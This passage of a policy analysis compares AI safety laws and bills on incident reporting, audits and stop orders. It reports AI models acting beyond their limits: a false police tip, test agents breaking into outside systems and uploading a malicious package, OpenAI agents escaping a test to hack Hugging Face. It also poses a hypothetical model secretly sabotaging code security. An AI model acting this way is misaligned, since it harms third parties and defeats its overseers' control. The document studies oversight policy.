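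The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

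The second duty is to publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, which most leading developers already publish with a new model, counts as this report if it contains the required information.

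Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the state in writing.

The third duty is to report any "critical safety incident". The Act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
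2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind covers a near miss. In the other three, the harm must already have happened.

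Fourth, a developer may not use contracts or retaliation to stop certain staff from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a manager who can address it. These reports matter because all the other information comes from the company itself.

### How the five laws differ

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The deadlines and penalties still differ, and the European and South Korean laws take a different approach.

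| Law | Framework and model reports | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Public | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Act |
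| Illinois SB 315 | Public | To the emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same group as California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | To the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | To the AI Office "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Workers, contractors and others under the EU's whistleblower directive |
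| South Korea AI Basic Act | Results of risk management go to the science ministry | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None in the Act |

California and Illinois also have a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Illinois figures come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed. Under that text, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until an internal investigation has removed every doubt. The text also requires large developers to file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts from January 2027 and to publish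 a framework from January 2028.

California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer with revenue of $400 million that concealed an incident would break the law without risking the civil penalty.

The American penalties are small relative to a large company's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. In the EU, the same company could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. A company might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general more than the American penalty.

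The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Its code of practice supplies most of the detail. Companies that sign the code promise to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore read much more than the public can, whereas in California both get the same framework and model reports.

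The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

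South Korea's duties are the least specific. A developer of a covered model must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. A developer faces a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often held up legislation. The definition of an incident is an example, because it determines whether any of these deadlines apply.

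### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The website had marked it as spam, and nobody is known to have acted on it. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

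Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. It applies to frontier models, which it defines by training compute, and Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If the total was below the threshold, the law only encouraged Anthropic to report.

Even if Haiku 4.5 was a frontier model, the tip almost certainly did not count as a critical safety incident. It did not involve stolen weights, injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. The fourth category requires the model to deceive its own developer, and this model gave false information to the police. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same.

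New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so the answer would not change if the tip were sent in 2027. In the EU, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights obligations under EU law, so a tip that an American spam filter stopped does not qualify. Anthropic would have had no deadline under South Korea's Act.

A federal bill might have covered the case. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce would decide which models the rules covered and how serious an event must be to require a report, so the tip would have qualified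 only if Commerce had set a low threshold.

The case also exposes a weakness in the deadlines. They start only when the developer notices an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. Suppose Anthropic noticed the tip 50 days after the model sent it, and every law covered it. The report would have been due by day 53 in New York and Illinois, day 57 under Moran's bill, and day 65 in California. Most of the delay would have come before any of the deadlines began to run.

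California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promised to review its agents' activity logs every week and then didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty, but the company decides whether to make such a promise.

### Models that broke into real systems

The cases in which models entered real computer systems during tests were more serious, but most probably did not meet California's definition either. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

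California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. These break-ins did nothing close to that. The remaining possibility is the fourth category, deception of the developer, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which makes this category hard to apply.

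The July case in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face comes closer to being a reportable incident. The agents got around their developer's controls, and a hacking test is not necessarily a test "designed to elicit" escape. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could reasonably argue that the agents found a technical flaw and deceived nobody.

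The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined reportable incidents in a way that would have suited these cases better. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also included a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. OpenAI would have found it difficult to argue that the Hugging Face escape was not reportable under that definition. The 2026 amendment replaced it with one based on California's.

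It is unclear whether EU law requires developers to report hacks that cause no physical harm. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which suggests it was meant to cover some of these hacks. But the underlying duty in Article 55 depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists harms such as death and damage to property. A developer could argue that unauthorised access alone is not on the list.

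The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that legal doubt about the scope of the Act's reporting duty may be part of the reason. It recommends that regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

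### The first year of California's law

SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through a state portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. The public has little evidence of how well the system works. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the underlying reports through a public records request.

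Two assessments from autumn 2026 support SB 53 as a beginning. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve colleagues, calls the law "a critical first step".

But they give different reasons. AEI values disclosure mainly as an alternative to rules that prescribe how a company must work. The Carnegie paper treats it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public unprotected. Disclosure reduces this dilemma because the state learns from companies while it decides what else to require.

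How to judge SB 53's first year depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to avoid prescriptive rules, the law is succeeding as long as companies publish frameworks and keep their promises. To succeed as a way of gathering evidence, it has to give officials facts they would not otherwise have had, and incident reporting has not yet done much of that. The 2026 break-ins became public largely because companies chose to disclose them or victims noticed, and most of them probably fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

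The Carnegie paper similarly recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and strengthen the pool of people who can evaluate models. It adds that early decisions about how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to prioritize, will shape the system for years. Its authors' unusually close knowledge of the law is a strength but also a reason for some caution, because one has since joined the state office that receives the reports and another now works at Anthropic.

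The name "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force's warning

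The federal government has also begun asking for incident reports. In October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, warned companies that they would not accept "delayed notification", weak efforts to fix problems or attempts to avoid responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

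The warning creates no legal duty and does not define an incident, set a deadline or specify a penalty. The task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules, but it started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for members to settle how the government should handle AI. One member, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

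Developers will probably take the warning seriously anyway, since the government is a large customer. Londono (2026) objects to this kind of pressure in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A company threatened with consequences for "delayed" notice can't know whether it has three days or 30. A short statute with a definition and a deadline would be fairer to companies and easier to enforce.

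Michael's system could eventually replace some state reports. California lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's incident rules if the Office of Emergency Services has found the federal requirements at least equivalent. Written guidance with firm deadlines might meet that condition, but a general warning would not.

### The case for disclosure

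Supporters argue first that disclosure places little burden on developers. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called it a "very light-touch approach", and the state Senate had passed it by 37 votes to none. Most leading companies already had frameworks and system cards. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the foundation for a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism". An endorsement from a company that must comply is good evidence that the burden is bearable, though it may also mean that the rules require little.

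A second advantage is that customers, investors and researchers can compare companies. SB 53's findings state that voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The law makes every large developer cover the same subjects, and the Illinois text also requires summaries in a machine-readable format. But developers still choose their own tests. If one reports a score of 40 percent on its hacking test and another reports 70 percent on a different one, a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. Comparison would be much easier if the states agreed on a few common tests.

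The strongest argument for requiring incident reports is that companies could learn from one another's failures. Any developer could make the mistake that connected Claude's test environment to the internet. If OpenAI had reported the RubyGems incident in May, and officials had sent an anonymous warning to the other developers, some might have checked their own test environments before the July break-ins.

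The present laws are not well designed to warn developers about incidents at other companies. California may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but its Act does not mention other developers, who have to wait for the anonymised yearly summary. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials in other states, but developers would still need someone to turn the reports into a usable warning.

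Learning from incidents also requires good evidence, but California requires reports to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. A developer could correctly report a model's escape and then delete the activity logs that would explain it. Requiring developers to keep the relevant logs and the exact version of the model would cost little and make the reports much more useful.

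### Empty documents and self-assessment

Critics object that a company can comply by publishing a document with very little substance. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its "approach" to ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could meet the requirement to define a threshold by promising to stop a release only if the model could destroy several cities.

Companies are legally required to do what their frameworks promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to "at least four weeks of testing by two outside groups" can be sued if it allows three weeks, but it would face much less legal risk if it had committed only to "appropriate testing". Public criticism counteracts this to some extent, especially because a company must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days, and replacing the first promise with the second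 would count as one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed a more direct solution in August, in which the federal government would set minimum standards for frameworks and arrange independent checks that developers meet them. This would keep developers from publishing the emptiest frameworks, but officials would have to specify what an adequate one contains, and AEI thinks prescriptive rules of that kind will become outdated. Minimum standards for procedure, such as how much time evaluators get, would probably stay useful longer than standards for particular tests.

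The second complaint is that companies assess their own work. They choose the tests, run them, and summarise the results. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An outsider who sees only the summary would struggle to prove that the exemption doesn't apply. Illinois has responded by requiring independent audits.

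### Who can blow the whistle

Employees are the other check on what companies report, but California's new protection covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger may not qualify. General Californian law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that doesn't involve one.

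Employees who qualify get fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an area where Illinois goes further. Illinois's engrossed text is weaker in one respect, because it relies on the state's general whistleblower law and lacks California's special rules on proof and court orders.

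The law firm also notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions. But the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more people than California's special rule, though it does not give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

### Too many reports, or too much in them

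Some critics worry that developers will report too much. A company that fears a penalty for missing an incident may report every jailbreak and every odd sentence in a transcript, and officials may then overlook the important cases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that "critical safety incident" is hard to define. It compares this to the difficulty with the 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident under that law.

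The evidence from 2026 suggests there are too few reports. California defines incidents so narrowly that a company could hardly overwhelm the state with qualifying reports. Legislators could also separate urgent reports from minor ones. Developers would tell the state within 72 hours about any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not it caused harm, and send a monthly list of minor cases such as the Philadelphia tip. A small team could then concentrate on the urgent reports and check the lists for patterns.

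Published reports could also help attackers. A framework that explained exactly how a company guards its weights would help a thief steal them, and a detailed account of a jailbreak would let others repeat it. SB 53 therefore lets companies remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

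These exceptions protect secrets but reduce public scrutiny. A company could label an embarrassing test result a security matter, and readers would see only a blank space with a short justification. Hackers could also target the state's collection of incident reports. The EU's approach is probably safer for the most sensitive details, since a regulator can read the full report and challenge doubtful omissions, while the public sees a summary.

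### Compelled speech

American disclosure laws also have to satisfy the First Amendment, and two 2024 rulings give developers some support for challenging them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that websites write reports about the risk that children would see harmful content. The court thought these laws made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

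A developer could use the same argument against SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about how likely catastrophes are. The state could reasonably answer that the social media cases concerned companies' views on other people's lawful speech, whereas a test of whether a model can help build a weapon concerns the safety of a product. A release date, a test score or the fact of a break-in is also much closer to the plain facts that courts usually let governments require companies to disclose.

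The incident reports would be easier to defend in court than the published frameworks, because they are confidential and mostly factual. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so developers would still have to report incidents if a court struck down the risk summaries.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

None of these laws directly requires a developer to say how much of its research is done by AI systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that a new framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The framework builds on the group's August plan, which called for regular, confidential federal access to information about internally deployed models and the automation of AI research.

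The proposal addresses a gap in the model reports. If agents design experiments, write the code and choose the best results, a company's models could improve much faster than its public releases suggest. The Carnegie paper also recommends that California prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate this research. SB 53 covers the subject only indirectly, through the confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that had not assessed the risk of automated research would have no assessment of it to summarise.

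Defining what firms must disclose is difficult. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and what would happen if the agent ran experiments and selected the best results. His questions concern proposals to *pause* self-improving AI, where the answer would decide whether a company could continue its work.

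A disclosure rule can tolerate a less exact definition, because a company unsure whether something is covered only has to add a paragraph to its report. The rule could also avoid the term "self-improvement" and require specific measures instead. A developer might report what share of its research computing its AI agents used without a person approving each experiment, how long the agents typically worked before someone checked the results, and which decisions about the next model they made alone. Officials could track these measures each quarter even if nobody agreed on when AI begins to improve itself.

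## Audits, conditions on release and powers to stop a model

A developer can comply with every disclosure law and still release a model on the same day it publishes alarming test results. Stronger duties take some decisions about release away from the developer. The table lists six of these duties in rough order of strength.

| Duty | What it involves | What the company can no longer decide alone |
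|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An outsider checks the company's safety work and reports on it | Whether it has kept its promises |
| Minimum security | The law sets a floor for protecting weights and containing models during tests | How little protection is enough |
| Safety evidence before release | The company must assess the model, and perhaps satisfy officials, before customers get it | Whether to release an untested model |
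| Rules on internal deployment | The law sets conditions on the staff's own use of a new model | When its staff can start using the model |
| Order to pause or withdraw | Officials can stop the training, use or sale of a particular model | Whether to carry on after officials object |
| Licence | The company needs permission before it trains or releases a model | Whether to begin |

Stop orders and licences lead to opposite results when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. A model keeps running until officials give reasons for an order to stop it, whereas a company that needs a licence can't go ahead until it has made the case for doing so.

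Some of these duties already exist. Illinois requires independent audits. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. China requires a filing before launch, which works much like a licence. The United States has no licence for frontier models, although Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration's unpublished testing framework amounts to one in practice.

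### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. Unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by the compute, revenue and spending tests described earlier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the department and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer would need a licensed verifier as well.

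In the yearly audit, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The company chooses and pays the firm, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor has access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job, including passages the company has removed from its public documents. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

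Such an audit would catch a company that promised four weeks of testing and did two, but not one whose promises were too weak from the start. The bill therefore creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks, including on the security of weights.

A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. The Under Secretary could license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would work continuously, cover internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. They would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the department saw it.

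The developer would again choose its own verifier from those with a licence. The U.S. House text doesn't specify who pays, but a company that has to "retain" a verifier will presumably pay it. The ban on payments that depend on the result appears only in the rules for the yearly audit, and the Under Secretary would have to extend it to verifiers through separate conflict-of-interest rules.

A verifier can recommend corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether this response is adequate, and the company must pass that opinion on to the department. The verification section does not itself require the company to follow the recommendations, but regulations might, since the bill asks the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

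The Under Secretary's rules would determine what every framework must contain, who could become a verifier and what an assessment had to cover. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", which understates it.

### How the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three steps:

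1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

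Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless an order stated otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a company couldn't evade it by distilling the model into a new one.

Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A company could therefore lose 45 days to an official's mistake before a judge looked at it.

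Read literally, the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk doesn't require the disaster itself to be close. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A Secretary could rely on this reading to act early, and a company would probably ask a court to reject it.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies some protection against informal pressure. It would also conflict with another bipartisan bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Congress would have to choose between the two departments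 or explain how their powers would work together.

The FRONTIER Act also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they register and pay a fee. This resembles a licence, but the Act gives the department no power to refuse a registration.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, sought to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

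### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

California legislators introduced two further bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December 2026. The legislature has not yet considered either bill, and its session does not start in earnest until 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so much of the detail could still change.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, the state's disclosure law. Its sponsor's summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes four main changes:

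- The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers.
- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before releasing them.
- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would expand to cover the losses of control in summer 2026.
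- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

The developer would therefore be unable to choose its evaluator, as it can under the FRONTIER Act. It would also have to do the assessment before its engineers start using the model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of risk from internal use, but does not require them to finish an assessment before that use begins.

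AB 1 would reach more companies too. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill also lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. The model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside SB 53 but count as a frontier model under AB 1. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 on the expectation that legislators will fix its technical problems.

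California can already sue a developer after an incident. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A lawsuit may lead to damages or better behaviour, but it cannot prevent the break-in that prompted it.

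### SB 27 and the pace of AI research by AI

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it, with Bonta as a sponsor. The bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

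The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a company could use for recursive self-improvement, and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. Focal News reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The agency could also require a minimum share of computing power for risk reduction, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Before taking such steps, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

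The furthest-reaching provisions could slow capability gains and even cap them. Mowshowitz supports the bill because it could seriously slow progress, and says it would have been far outside the political mainstream a year ago. Other senators went further the same day with a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

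A cap set as a share of a company's computing power is easy to state, but the amount it allows grows as the company buys more chips. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. A company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for AI research by AI. If it bought another 100,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 40,000. The research would speed up without breaking the cap, and a smaller rival would have a much lower limit. An absolute cap would avoid this, but the agency would have to keep revising it as chips and algorithms improved.

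Self-improvement is hard to define, which matters more here than in a disclosure rule because a company close to its limit would have good reason to label research as maintenance. The independent evaluators would need activity logs as well as accounts to tell the two apart.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. If the final law covered exactly five, the sixth could catch up without any of these limits. It would then presumably need to join the list, perhaps just as it was about to take the lead.

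### What two British committees want

The Commons business committee's *Guardrails for growth* says Britain has weak controls on internal deployment, among other gaps, and recommends a statutory duty to prevent harm. Developers could choose their own precautions but would be answerable if those proved inadequate. If Parliament drafted the duty broadly, it could apply to a model used only by the developer's staff or to one whose weights the developer had published. The duty alone would not let an official stop a model at short notice, so Parliament would also need to give someone the power to issue orders.

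In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but nobody coordinates them, so people who are harmed can be left without a remedy. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though these businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

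This regulator would have a different job from AISI's. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, whereas AISI mostly studies dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could pass every fairness test and still be able to hack into a power company. A single regulator could do both jobs, but it would need two quite different kinds of expert.

### A serious but uncertain finding

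Suppose an outside auditor at a very large American developer finds signs that a new model secretly weakens the security checks in code it writes. The company's staff already use the model for much of their AI research. The auditor puts the chance that this will lead to a catastrophe at 5 to 15 percent. The auditor needs six weeks of tests to be more certain, but a Chinese competitor is three weeks behind.

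| Design | Who could act | What would probably happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The developer | It stays in use unless the company's framework promises otherwise |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, then the Commerce Secretary | It stays in use unless the Secretary issues an order |
| AB 1 | The embedded evaluator, then the Office of Emergency Services | It depends on whether the finding justifies an emergency order |
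| SB 27 | The Office of Emergency Services | The waiting period may have kept it out of AI research so far |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | It probably stays in use, because the company has not put it on the market |
| Britain's voluntary system | The developer, with advice from AISI | It stays in use unless the company agrees to stop |
| A licence that covers internal use | The licensing authority | The authority could suspend the licence during the tests |

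Under the FRONTIER Act, the process depends mostly on whether the verifier considers the risk imminent. If not, the verifier has seven days to report that its earlier approval no longer holds, and the company then has another 21 days to send the department its response. The model could stay in use for all 28 days.

If the verifier considers the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could then last 45 days, just long enough for the six weeks of tests. The bill lets the Secretary restrict the model for particular purposes without stopping all use, so the company might have to stop using it for AI research but could still use it to answer customers' questions.

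The verifier would also have to apply the bill's general standard, that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Say the model would bring benefits worth $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $20 billion. At a probability of 5 percent, the expected loss is

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

and the model passes. At 15 percent, the expected loss is $3 billion and the model fails. Both figures are within the auditor's own range, so the test can't settle the case. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. The company could argue that staying ahead of a Chinese competitor is itself a benefit, and that the competitor's progress is therefore a reason to accept more risk.

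AB 1 might do better because the evaluator would already be on site and the company would have had to assess the model before staff used it. But the official summary mentions emergency orders mainly with critical safety incidents, and a worrying audit result may not count as one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials could halt the training of a model in an emergency. Halting the next model's training would only indirectly address the risks of a model that staff already use.

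SB 27 would be most useful before the problem arose. If the company had to wait 60 days before using the model for AI research, the auditor could finish the six weeks of tests in that time. After the wait, a quarterly review could come up to three months too late, unless the final law let the agency act sooner.

A licence would require the company to satisfy officials that the model wasn't sabotaging code, so officials wouldn't have to prove that it was. This is the safest arrangement if the auditor is right about the sabotage, but if the auditor is wrong, the company loses its lead for nothing.

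### Conflicts of interest

Supporters argue that companies should not have the final say on the safety of products they want to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, though usually only with the developer's consent, so "entirely" is an overstatement.

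An outside auditor also has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it, because a harsh report could lose the auditor next year's contract. The conflict would be especially bad in this industry, because an auditor with only three clients could lose a third of its income if one left.

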